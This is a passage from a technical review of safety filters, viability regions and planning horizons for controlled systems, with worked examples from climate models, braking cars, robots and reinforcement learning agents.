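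The shelter consists of states with enough knowledge for renewables to displace fossil fuels unaided, and a thin glade lies beneath it. In the backwater, even the energy-transition policy is too weak to make renewables competitive. People can still keep carbon and output within bounds by switching between normal and low growth, which has the same effect as a constant rate in between. At 2.7%, for example, carbon settles at 315 gigatonnes and output at about $44 trillion. If the lowest available growth rate were above about 2.95%, the backwater would disappear, leaving only eddies.

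Kittel and colleagues represent the present with rough figures from around 2015: 240 gigatonnes, $70 trillion and 5 × 10¹¹ gigajoules. In that state, renewables supply 1.5% of energy, and knowledge fades by about 10 billion gigajoules a year while production adds only about 7 billion. The model therefore drifts towards the fossil end state by default, as *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) also notes. Under the energy-transition policy, production adds 14 billion gigajoules a year, so knowledge grows.

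The algorithm places this state in a time-limited lake. In the model, humanity can either push the energy transition and exceed the carbon limit for a while on the way to the shelter, or restrict growth and manage a fossil economy forever.

That result is uncertain. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained a learning agent on the same model and found that the timing of carbon taxes and renewable subsidies is crucial. According to Kittel and colleagues, that work suggests the present is in a glade, so no crossing is necessary. The grid may explain the disagreement, because the glade is thin and the algorithm approximates capture basins from the inside, so it can miss states that have an acceptable route to the shelter. Finding one such route from the present state would settle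 the question. For viability kernels, the algorithm errs the other way and can label a state manageable when it is not.

### A map of existential risk without equations

Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, propose a similar map for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In their main example, one axis measures the world's distance from a future with "unfriendly" AI and the other its distance from a future with "friendly" AI. When either distance falls below zero, the world has entered that future permanently. The unfriendly future corresponds to a trench, and the friendly one resembles a shelter, except that people can steer a system out of a shelter and the world can't leave the friendly future.

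The map can help people see what they disagree about. Two researchers may agree on how a research programme would change the world's path but disagree about where the world is now. They then disagree about the reaction margin, with one expecting the programme to work in time and the other expecting it to come too late.

Nobody can compute regions from this map yet. Shovelain and Kristoffersson leave the measure of distance open, listing candidates such as working hours, bits of information and probability. They suggest updating a probability distribution over positions with a transition matrix, but give no numbers for the matrix. The speed of movement along a path is also unknown, since a few discoveries could move the world a long way at once. To find glades and lakes, someone would also have to specify what happens by default and what each intervention changes. Kittel and colleagues' model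 includes all of this, though in crude form.

### How much the labels depend on

Even with a computable model, the labels don't indicate how long the system would take to reach a region. The definitions require only that it can get there in finite time, which could be a day or a century. Kittel and colleagues' algorithm also rescales time so that the system moves at nearly the same speed everywhere, which leaves the regions unchanged but discards the durations.

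Without management, the carbon model goes from its present state to over the carbon limit in about 22 years. Low growth alone can prevent this only if it starts within about five years. If governments needed ten years to agree on it, the reaction margin would be minus five years, but the state would still count as manageable, because Heitzig and colleagues assume that management can start at once. They suggest including any inertia in the state, and a designer could treat a slow overseer the same way.

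Hellmann and colleagues' *survivability* does include time. It is the share of acceptable starting states from which the system stays acceptable up to time t:

S(t) = volume of the states that stay acceptable until t / volume of X⁺

Random sampling can estimate this measure for systems with many variables, where grids fail. But it is an average over starting states, so the system's actual state may be unsafe even when the value is high.

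The labels also depend on what counts as the default. If people came to regard 2.7% growth as normal, the backwater states near 315 gigatonnes and $44 trillion would become a shelter, even with no change in the economy or the atmosphere. For a software agent, "nobody intervenes" could mean that it halts or that it carries out its last instruction. Suppose it is halfway through moving a database and the old copy still works. If it halts, the service keeps running, so the state is a shelter. If it would go on to delete the old copy before checking the new one, the state is not a shelter, because someone has to stop the agent.

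The classification depends just as much on which states count as desirable. Raising the carbon limit from 345 to 351 gigatonnes would make the fossil end state acceptable and turn the states around it into a shelter. Lowering the limit to match 350 parts per million, the stricter boundary that some Earth-system scientists propose, would put the present state in the failure set.

Finally, the definitions of the regions don't include a penalty for steering. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) trains agents on the carbon model with a reward that penalizes the use of each policy. Under this reward, staying in a state can lose too much reward to be worthwhile, even though the framework counts that state as manageable.

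## Intervening at the last safe moment or earlier

A *least-restrictive filter* is a safety filter that leaves the agent's *nominal policy*, the one that pursues its task, in charge for as long as possible. It steps in only at the edge of the backward reachable tube, where the value function V is zero. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The filter reads the state x.
2. The nominal policy proposes an action.
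3. The filter looks up V(x).
4. If V(x) is positive, the proposed action goes ahead. If V(x) is zero, the filter substitutes the safe action, which is the one that does most to raise V.

In the braking example, V is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle if the car braked fully. At 20 m/s, V reaches zero when the car is 40 m from the obstacle, and the filter brakes fully at that point.

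The filter guarantees that an agent starting outside the tube never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal policy proposes or the disturbance does within its limits. The guarantee holds only if V and the state are known exactly and the filter switches away from the nominal policy the instant V reaches zero.

### What one missed step costs

On the cliff grid, a filter without delay checks where the proposed action leads and brakes if that state is irrecoverable. At speed 2, braking saves the agent at any distance except 1.

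Suppose the filter misses one step and the nominal action goes through. If the agent holds its speed of 2, it moves two cells and then needs a distance of at least 2, so starting distances of 1 to 3 are too close. If it accelerates to speed 3, it moves three cells and then needs a distance of at least 4, so every starting distance up to 6 is too close. The table shows the largest distance that is too close at each speed.

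| Speed | No delay | One missed step, speed held | One missed step, agent may accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns agree at speed 4 because that is the top speed. A designer who knows that the nominal policy never accelerates near the cliff can use the "speed held" column. A filter that must work with any nominal policy needs the larger distances in the last column.

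### The one-step expanded tube

Borquez makes the same correction for systems that move continuously but update their controls at intervals of Δt. The *one-step expanded tube* contains every state from which the system could enter the ordinary tube within one interval if both the nominal policy and the disturbance pushed it there.

Let V_Δ(x, t) be the lowest value of V that the system can reach between time t and Δt under the worst actions and disturbances. For a very short time δ, this lowest value is either the present one or the lowest that the system can still reach after δ:

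V_Δ(x, t) = min{ V(x), min over u, min over d, of V_Δ(x(t+δ), t+δ) }

To first order, the state's movement changes V_Δ by δ(∂V_Δ/∂t + ∇V_Δ · f). Letting δ shrink to zero gives

min{ ∂V_Δ/∂t + H_Δ(x, ∇V_Δ), V(x) − V_Δ(x, t) } = 0, with V_Δ(x, Δt) = V(x)

H_Δ(x, ∇V_Δ) = min over u, min over d, of ∇V_Δ · f(x, u, d)

This is the variational inequality for the ordinary tube, except that V replaces the signed distance ℓ, the horizon is one control interval, and the agent's action minimizes the value instead of maximizing it. Existing solvers can therefore compute the expanded tube. The new filter switches to the safe action as soon as V_Δ, computed for a full interval, is zero or less.

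Suppose the car at 20 m/s can accelerate at 2 m/s² and updates its controls every 0.1 s. In one interval it can travel 2.0 m and gain enough speed to lengthen its stopping distance by 0.8 m. The trigger therefore moves from 40 m to 42.8 m.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drives at a fixed 0.3 m/s and can turn at up to 0.75 radians per second, while a random disturbance shifts it at up to 0.03 m/s. The robot has to cross a 2 m by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles. The nominal policy deliberately ignores the obstacles, so avoiding them is left entirely to the filter. Each filter had 100 runs at each of four control intervals. The last two columns show the median distance the robot went into an obstacle in failed runs.

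| Control interval | Safe runs, ordinary tube | Safe runs, expanded tube | Depth, ordinary tube | Depth, expanded tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

(The highest number of safe runs is 89 in Borquez's text but 86 in the table.) Collisions also came later with the expanded tube, after a median of 6.4 to 11.3 seconds instead of 5.4 to 5.7.

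These results are surprising given the paper's Proposition 1, which states that the expanded tube guarantees safety if the robot starts outside it. According to the proof, the robot can't be in the ordinary tube after one interval under the nominal policy, because the expanded tube contains every state from which the policy could bring it there in that time. The robot is therefore either outside both tubes, where the nominal policy can continue, or between the two boundaries, where the filter takes over. In the second case, the proof relies on the earlier result that the safe controller can keep the system out of the ordinary tube.

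That result assumes a controller that can change its action at every instant. In the simulation, the safe action also stays fixed for a whole interval. With a 0.4 s interval, the robot travels 12 cm and turns by up to 17° before it can change its action. If it turns hard left to avoid one obstacle and needs to turn right for the next one partway through the interval, the correction comes too late. Borquez acknowledges this mismatch and writes that the method "does not provide guarantees". One remedy is to compute the tube in discrete time from the start, as on the cliff grid, where every action lasts a full step.

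Oddly, the expanded tube also worked better at longer intervals. Borquez suggests this is because the expansion guards against a nominal policy that steers towards danger as fast as possible. The actual nominal policy didn't do this, so the robot had spare margin, which grew with the interval. Some of the improvement may therefore come from acting earlier. Engineers often enlarge the tube by a margin they choose by hand, and the simulations don't compare the expanded tube with one enlarged that way.

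### A following distance that includes the response time

Road vehicles need a similar rule for longer delays. At Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules based on the legal duty of care. For two cars driving in the same direction, the safe distance is

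d_min = vr + ½αr² + (v + αr)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, r its response time, α the fastest it might accelerate before it responds and b the rate at which it then brakes. The front car drives at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². With a response time of 1 s, the terms are

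20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

With a response time of 0.5 s they are

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

A car with no delay would need 25 m. If the designer assumes a response time of 0.5 s and the car actually takes 1 s, the gap can be 16 m too short.

The formula includes acceleration because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the rule doesn't restrict what the rear car does during the response time, so in the worst case it accelerates as hard as it can. This acceleration accounts for 11.5 m of the 56.5 m. The first three terms are the same calculation as the one-step expansion, but with the response time in place of the control interval and a gentler braking rate.

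The last term shortens the distance because the front car also needs room to stop. If it hit a wall and stopped instantly, a gap of 56.5 m would not be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that a car following the rules never causes an accident, and that there are no accidents if everyone follows them. They do not claim to prevent every accident, since a car boxed in by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The values of parameters such as b_f are therefore partly a matter of policy, and the researchers propose setting them with regulators.

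Two cars driving towards each other in the same lane must both allow for the full response time, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes in its formal verification of the rules. With the same speeds and response time as before, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², each can travel 81.5 m before stopping, so they need 163 m between them.

Under Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS), the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below d_min and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS therefore works like a least-restrictive filter, but it can trigger well before the last safe moment because its braking rate of 4 m/s² represents comfortable braking. If the rear car could brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, it would still avoid a collision from 56.5 m with a response time of about 2 s. In that case, the rule gives the car an extra second to respond but requires a longer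 gap.

### Letting safety fall only in proportion to what is left

A filter can also intervene gradually. A *control barrier function* h measures safety and is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The filter chooses the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ limits how fast h may fall relative to its present size. Far from danger, h is large and the condition rarely restricts the agent. As the agent nears the edge, the condition gradually tightens until h may not fall at all. Since h cannot shrink faster than exponentially, it never reaches zero.

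In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that h at each step is at least c times its value at the previous step, for some c between 0 and 1. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows that this ensures safety, because after k steps h is at least cᵏ times its starting value and so can't become negative. With c = 0.8, a margin of 100 m can fall to 80 m in the first step and 64 m in the second.

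*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) writes c as 1 − s, where s sets how early the filter intervenes. At s = 1, the filter checks only that the next state is still safe, so it acts as late as possible. As s approaches zero, it intervenes earlier and allows only slow changes in the margin.

The effect on delay is easiest to see if the agent can set its speed directly. With h equal to the distance d from an obstacle, the condition becomes

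v ≤ γd

Suppose the filter then misses its updates for t seconds and the agent continues at the same speed. The agent covers at most γdt, which is less than d if γt is below 1. With γ = 0.5 per second, the agent survives any delay shorter than 2 s. The same limit applies if the agent holds every command for t seconds. If every command uses a distance reading that is t seconds old, γt has to stay at or below a stricter limit of 1/e, or about 0.37.

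The extra tolerance slows the agent down. An agent with a top speed of 20 m/s, starting 100 m from the obstacle, gets within 10 m of it in 5.8 s at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.2, it can survive delays of up to 5 s but takes 11.5 s to get equally close.

### When the brakes are limited

A real car can't set its speed directly. To follow v = γd exactly, it has to slow down at a rate of γv. At 20 m/s and γ = 0.5, that is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes in the example can deliver. With braking limited to 5 m/s², γ can be at most 0.25, and the car has to start slowing at 80 m, twice its stopping distance.

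This is a common problem with barrier functions. The standard definition, which Dallas and colleagues give, places no limit on the available actions, so a function can satisfy it and still require harder braking than the car is capable of, leaving the filter with no permitted action. Borquez and colleagues note that it is still difficult in general to construct valid barrier functions for systems with limited controls and disturbances.

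Their solution is to use the value function V as the barrier function, since it already takes the limits into account. In the braking example, braking at a rate u makes V fall at a rate of v(1 − u/a), where a is the strongest possible braking. The filter therefore requires

u ≥ a(1 − γV/v)

With γ = 0.5 and the car still at 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking beyond 80 m, 2.5 m/s² at 60 m and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. For any γ, the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can do.

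The rule about delay also applies here. If the car keeps its present braking for t seconds, its speed doesn't rise, so V falls by at most γVt and stays positive if γt is below 1. A designer who knows the response time can therefore choose γ smaller than 1 divided by that time. As γ grows, the filter acts more like a last-moment filter, and the delay it can tolerate shrinks to zero. This calculation assumes that the car is not accelerating when the delay starts and that the model of its braking is exact.

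Borquez and colleagues compared this *smooth blending filter* with two filters that intervene only at the boundary, where V is zero. One is the least-restrictive filter. The other, the *smooth least-restrictive filter*, chooses the action closest to the nominal one among those that keep V from falling. In a simulated blimp flight among spherical obstacles, both clipped obstacles slightly because the grid and the time steps made them switch late. The blending filter kept clear of the obstacles at both values of γ. At γ = 0.75 its route was winding and inefficient, while at γ = 4 the blimp flew fairly close to the edge of the tube. A barrier function based on the distance to the obstacles gave similar results to the blending filter at γ = 4 but was somewhat more cautious.

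They also drove a small wheeled robot among real obstacles. To prevent accidental collisions, they made the two boundary filters switch at V = 0.05 instead of zero. The blending filter with γ = 0.5 kept furthest from the obstacles, but it used more control effort and had a higher overall cost than the same filter with γ = 2.

Borquez and colleagues recommend the blending filter with a high γ, which performs well and needs little tuning. That advice suits controllers that update very quickly. Their rocket simulation updated every 0.0005 s, so even γ = 50 made γt only 0.025. With updates every 0.1 s, the same γ would make γt 5, far above the limit of 1.

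The method needs the gradient of V, which may not exist everywhere. If a robot drives straight at a round obstacle, a hard left and a hard right turn are equally good, and V has a kink at that heading. Borquez and colleagues handled this by using the gradient on one side of the kink. They also tried a neural network, which smoothed out the kink. In their test, it made the unsafe set slightly larger, which is an error on the safe side.

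*Control barrier-value functions* build the gradual limit into the reachability calculation itself. Dallas and colleagues use them because an ordinary barrier function looks only at the present state, so it can intervene abruptly or too late to prevent a failure further ahead. With s for the time from now, a control barrier-value function is

V_γ(x) = max over controls, of the min over future times s, of e^(γs) ℓ(x(s))

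The factor e^(γs) gives later distances more weight. If the distance shrinks exponentially at rate γ, its product with this factor stays constant, so the filter can permit the decrease. In the variational inequality, the term ∂V/∂t + H becomes ∂V_γ/∂t + H + γV_γ, which allows the value to fall at a rate proportional to its size.

The factor is always positive, so it doesn't change which states count as safe. A car at 40 m that brakes fully ends at a distance of zero, and zero times any factor is still zero. Dallas and colleagues also treat γ as an extra state variable, so they can adjust it after training the network.

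Updating at intervals is also a problem for barrier functions, because a condition that holds at the start of an interval can fail before the end. For example, if a car at 20 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1 s, it travels 21 m, not the 20 m predicted from its initial speed alone. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) includes such second-order changes in the condition.

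*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) tightens the condition by a margin at each update to achieve the same effect. This guarantees that h stays at zero or above for the whole interval, but only if the filter can find an action that satisfies the tightened condition. The guarantee covers rescuing actions as well as nominal ones, unlike the proof for the expanded tube.

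### Margins measured in time

An engineer who knows only that V is 60 m can't tell whether a person who needs 5 s to respond will be fast enough, because that also depends on speed. At 20 m/s, 60 m takes only 3 s to cover. *Time robustness* directly measures how early or late events can be before a plan fails.

*Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure that allows for both early and late events. It builds on *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements with deadlines, such as "reach zone A at some point between steps 10 and 14". For a simple condition that is true at step t, the measure is the largest τ for which the condition is true at every step from t − τ to t + τ. If the condition is false at step t, the measure is the negative of the largest τ for which the condition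 is false at every step in that range.

For compound requirements, the rules are:

- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two.
- "At some time in a window" has the largest value in the window.
- "At all times in a window" has the smallest.

If the result is 4, every condition in the requirement can shift by up to four steps, some earlier and others later, and the plan will still satisfy it.

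Earlier measures considered only shifts in one direction, which can overstate the tolerance for timing errors. Suppose a robot can pass through a wall if gate A or gate B is open. When it arrives, gate A has been open for the last two steps and is about to close. Gate B opened one step ago and will stay open for two more. If both gates run two steps early, the robot can use gate B, and if both run two steps late, it can use gate A. The tolerance appears to be two steps in either direction. But if gate A runs one step early and gate B two steps late, both are closed. The combined measure gives the correct tolerance of one step.

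Rodionova and colleagues then searched for the most robust plan for an agent that must reach zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. The table shows how many steps early or late each plan can be.

| What the search maximises | Tolerance for running early | Tolerance for running late | Tolerance for shifts in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
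| Late only | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The plan that best tolerates running early fails if it runs even one step late. In the combined plan, the agent spends at least nine consecutive steps in each zone: four before and four after a step within the required window. Finding this plan took 12 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for the plans that tolerate shifts in only one direction.

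*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes time shifts that are the same for every part of a system from shifts that differ between parts. The tolerance for equal shifts is easier to compute, but it can overstate how much delay the system survives when only one part is late. Neither paper's measure covers a process that runs at the wrong speed. A plan that tolerates a backup starting four minutes late may still fail if the backup starts on time but takes twice as long. The measures also describe a fixed plan, so an agent that can change its plan may survive longer delays.

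### How people respond to abrupt and gradual filters

When a person is at the controls, a late override can also come as a surprise. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared an abrupt, least-restrictive filter with a gradual one in a realistic car-racing simulator. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the least-restrictive filter, 29 with the gradual one, and 25 without help. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, if any, then unassisted for another five. The researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance in the second session, to control for the effect of expecting it.

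Both filters used the same value function, which a neural network had learned in more than three weeks of simulated driving. The network estimated the value that would remain after each possible action, so the filters needed no equations for how the car moves. The abrupt filter took over completely when the value reached zero. The gradual filter chose the steering, throttle and braking closest to the driver's input that kept at least a fixed fraction of the current value. On-screen arrows showed what either filter was changing.

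The gradual filter intervened for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the abrupt one. But it changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on controls that each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the gradual filter felt significantly more in control, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied than those with the abrupt filter. Their sense of control was not significantly lower than that of unassisted drivers. "Least-restrictive" therefore describes how long a filter leaves the nominal policy alone, not how restricted a driver feels.

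The evidence on safety is weaker. The gradual filter significantly reduced failures compared with unassisted driving, mainly by keeping cars on the track. It also had fewer failures than the abrupt filter, but not statistically significantly fewer. Oh and colleagues conclude that the gradual filter is at least as robust as the abrupt one, although a non-significant difference in groups of 29 can't rule out that it is slightly worse. Both filters updated 30 times a second, so the experiment did not test the longer delays that in theory favour early intervention.

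The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly without racing experience. The simulator did not move, so they could judge smoothness only from what they saw and what they felt through the controls. Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers who use the gradual filter for a long time may come to depend on it and learn less.

The study does not separate the effect of acting earlier from that of acting more gently, because the abrupt filter both acted late and ignored the driver's input when it took over. Testing the smooth least-restrictive filter could separate them, because it also waits for the boundary but then stays as close as it can to the driver's input.

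## How far ahead a planner must look

The filters in the previous section look up a precomputed value that accounts for the whole future. For many systems nobody has computed such a value, so the agent has to simulate an action's consequences before taking it. It can simulate only a limited number of steps, called its *lookahead horizon*. A planner that ignores everything beyond its horizon can approve an action that looks safe but leads to a state from which it cannot recover.

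### A cliff just beyond the horizon

Suppose the agent on the cliff grid is at distance 10 with speed 4 and wants to hold its speed. This would take it to distance 6, which is irrecoverable at that speed. Even with the hardest braking from there, it would move to distance 3, then 1, then over the edge on the fourth step. A planner with a horizon of three steps finds a three-action sequence that avoids a fall within those steps, so it approves holding speed. A planner with a horizon of four finds that every sequence that starts by holding speed ends in a fall, so it brakes at once and survives. One step later, the three-step planner can also predict the fall, but by then no action can prevent it.

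Four steps are enough anywhere on this grid, because an agent in an irrecoverable state falls within three more steps whatever it does. Thomas and colleagues assume that every system they consider has such a limit, H*. For a car, H* is at most the time it needs to stop. A car moving at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 4 seconds, which is 40 steps at ten planning steps per second.

The assumption excludes systems in which failure can be certain but arbitrarily far off. Even a finite H* can be very large. For example, a spacecraft with too little fuel to return home may fly normally for months before its air runs out.

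### The penalty that makes a distant failure count

Most reinforcement learning agents can also neglect a distant failure because they *discount* the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, an event 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. An agent may therefore accept a failure that it predicts perfectly, in order to get a reward now.

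Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty has to be to prevent this. They treat failure as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it loses C at every step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one as long as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. The unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward for H* steps, followed by a penalty of C at every step forever. The safe action earns at least the minimum reward at every step, since the agent can avoid failure from then on. C has to be large enough that the safe action's worst-case total is higher than the unsafe action's best-case total.

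Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10. The unsafe action earns at most 9.6 before the failure and loses 90.4 × C after it. The safe action earns at least 0, so C must exceed 9.6/90.4, or about 0.11, to guarantee that the safe action is better. The last column shows the total penalty, C/(1 − γ), valued at the moment of failure.

| H* | Weight of an event H* steps away | C must exceed | Total penalty |
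|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

A designer who simply chose C = 1 would be covered only up to an H* of 68. (By the paper's own definitions, the failure can come one step later than the proof allows, because entering the irrecoverable state also takes a step. Replacing H* with H* + 1 corrects this and raises C only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12 in the first row.)

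Discounting less reduces the penalty sharply. With γ = 0.999, an H* of 1,000 requires a C of only 1.7. But each learning update then brings two estimates of the value only 0.1% closer together, instead of 1%, so learning can take much longer.

Large penalties also slow learning. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, higher values led to fewer failures, but the agent took longer to learn its task. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in a small grid world that replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with random ones.

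The formula also assumes that each action has one certain outcome. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, in which an action counts as unsafe if it leads to failure with probability at least p whatever the agent does later. They write q for the smallest probability that such a failure comes within H steps. Their condition can hold only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they note that q is at most p, so no penalty is large enough. This makes sense because raising the penalty also makes actions just below the threshold less attractive, since they count as safe but fail almost as often as those just above it.

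Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the threshold by looking for the policy with the lowest chance of failure. They consider tasks that eventually end and do not discount. The one-off penalty for failure then has to exceed

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, and K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. K is 1 if outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as they become random. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a D of 1,000, the penalty is 1,000 if K is 1 and 10,000 if K is 0.1. Without discounting, the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

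### Tests with simulated robots

In 2021, Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward. The half-cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others if they fell over.

After each attempt, the algorithm retrains a group of neural networks that predict the robot's next state. It then simulates ten-step futures from states the robot has visited, and improves the policy using both real and simulated experience. It calculates C from the rewards seen so far.

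In five runs per robot, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four safe-learning methods that don't use a predictive model, with far fewer failures. Without a penalty, the algorithm learned about as fast but failed more often. A horizon of 10 worked slightly better than one of 5.

These robots suit the method because they fall soon after losing balance, so the results are weak evidence about systems with a long H*. The theorem for learned models doesn't cover the tested program. It applies only if the agent plans for the worst of several predicted outcomes, but Thomas and colleagues used the average because planning for the worst made the agent explore too little.

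### Ending every plan somewhere safe

A planner doesn't have to look ahead as far as a possible failure if it can check that its plan ends in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which a fallback policy can keep the system safe forever. For a car, this set could include being stopped off the road.

A *predictive safety filter* applies this check to each action that the nominal policy proposes. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe it as an optimisation problem. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of T actions that:

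- starts as close as possible to the proposed action,
- satisfies the safety constraints throughout, according to the model, and
- ends in the terminal safe set.

The filter applies the first action of this sequence, then solves the problem again from the new state. If the proposed action can start such a sequence, the filter applies it unchanged.

The guarantee works by induction. If the filter has a valid plan now, the rest of that plan is still valid after one step, and adding one step of the fallback policy restores it to full length. The fallback must therefore be able to keep the system inside the terminal set. If the set only excluded failures, a plan could end at distance 1 with speed 2 on the cliff grid. Even braking takes the agent over the edge from there, so no action could extend the plan.

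A solver may still fail to find a valid plan when one exists. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) then keeps following the last plan it found, with one fewer step left each time, until the system reaches the terminal set.

With this check, a horizon that is too short makes the agent slower, not less safe. Suppose the terminal set on the cliff grid contains only states where the agent is stopped at a positive distance from the cliff. With a horizon of two steps, the agent must be able to stop with its second action, so it can never go faster than speed 1, even far from the cliff. It needs a horizon of five steps to use its top speed of 4. A larger terminal set also allows higher speeds. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, the set can include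 moving states from which the agent can continue safely, but someone first has to identify them.

A predictive filter avoids computing a value for every state in advance, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. According to Schoellig and colleagues, if the system is linear and its constraints have flat boundaries, this problem is a quadratic program, which is a standard and fairly easy type. For nonlinear systems the problem is nonconvex, and a solver can stop at a poor solution.

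The induction also assumes that the system moves as the model predicts. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows constraint violations with a penalty. That solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. Schoellig and colleagues describe a preventive approach that tightens the plan's constraints to leave room for a known amount of error.

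### Simulating the fallback

*Model predictive shielding* replaces the optimisation with a simulation. The shield predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, then simulates a fixed fallback policy from there for N steps. If the fallback brings the system safely to rest, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over immediately. Every action that passes leads to a state where the fallback works, so the agent can always switch to the fallback at the next step.

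The shield accepts a state only if this particular fallback can keep the agent safe from there. If the fallback can only brake, the shield rejects a state from which a car could swerve around an obstacle but could not stop before hitting it.

The fallback also ignores the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that head for a goal, stop at an obstacle and then try the same route again. In the paper's dynamic version, when an action fails the check, a planner searches for the sequence of n actions with the most reward, including the learned policy's estimate of the reward that would follow. Every state in the sequence must pass the fallback simulation. If the planner finds no such sequence, the ordinary fallback acts. The policy also learns from the planner's choices, so its actions fail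 the check less often as training continues.

In this design, the fallback simulation runs N steps ahead to keep the agent safe. The planner's own horizon of n steps affects only how much reward the agent earns. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough search, the reward lost during recovery is at most of order γⁿ. This guarantee is weak for a short horizon. With γ = 0.99 and n = 5, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the reward earned during recovery depends almost entirely on how well the policy estimates later rewards.

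They tested both versions on 13 simulated tasks, with n = 5 and five training runs per task. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic version needed 76% fewer shield interventions. The table shows four of these tasks. The gates are openings in two rotating walls around the goal.

| Task and type of agent | Interventions per attempt, original | Dynamic | Reward, original | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
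| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

In the third task, the original shield kept pushing the agent back from the first gate, and by the end of training most runs never got past it. Banerjee and colleagues report an overall gain in reward of 29%, although averaging their published results over all 13 tasks gives about 40%. Agents trained without a shield, using three standard methods that only discourage failures during training, learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles and earned negative rewards in all eight moving-obstacle tasks.

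The planner took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code. A car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time, so a designer would have to speed up the search or count the delay as part of the response time. The method also requires a perfect model in which nothing happens by chance.

### Replanning only in safe places

Events outside the agent's control increase the number of futures a planner has to consider. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) reduce that number by letting the agent replan only in certain states. They call a state *safe* if outside events alone can't put the goal permanently out of reach, so an agent in a safe state can stop and plan for as long as it needs. To get from one safe state to the next, it uses a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever events occur along the way.

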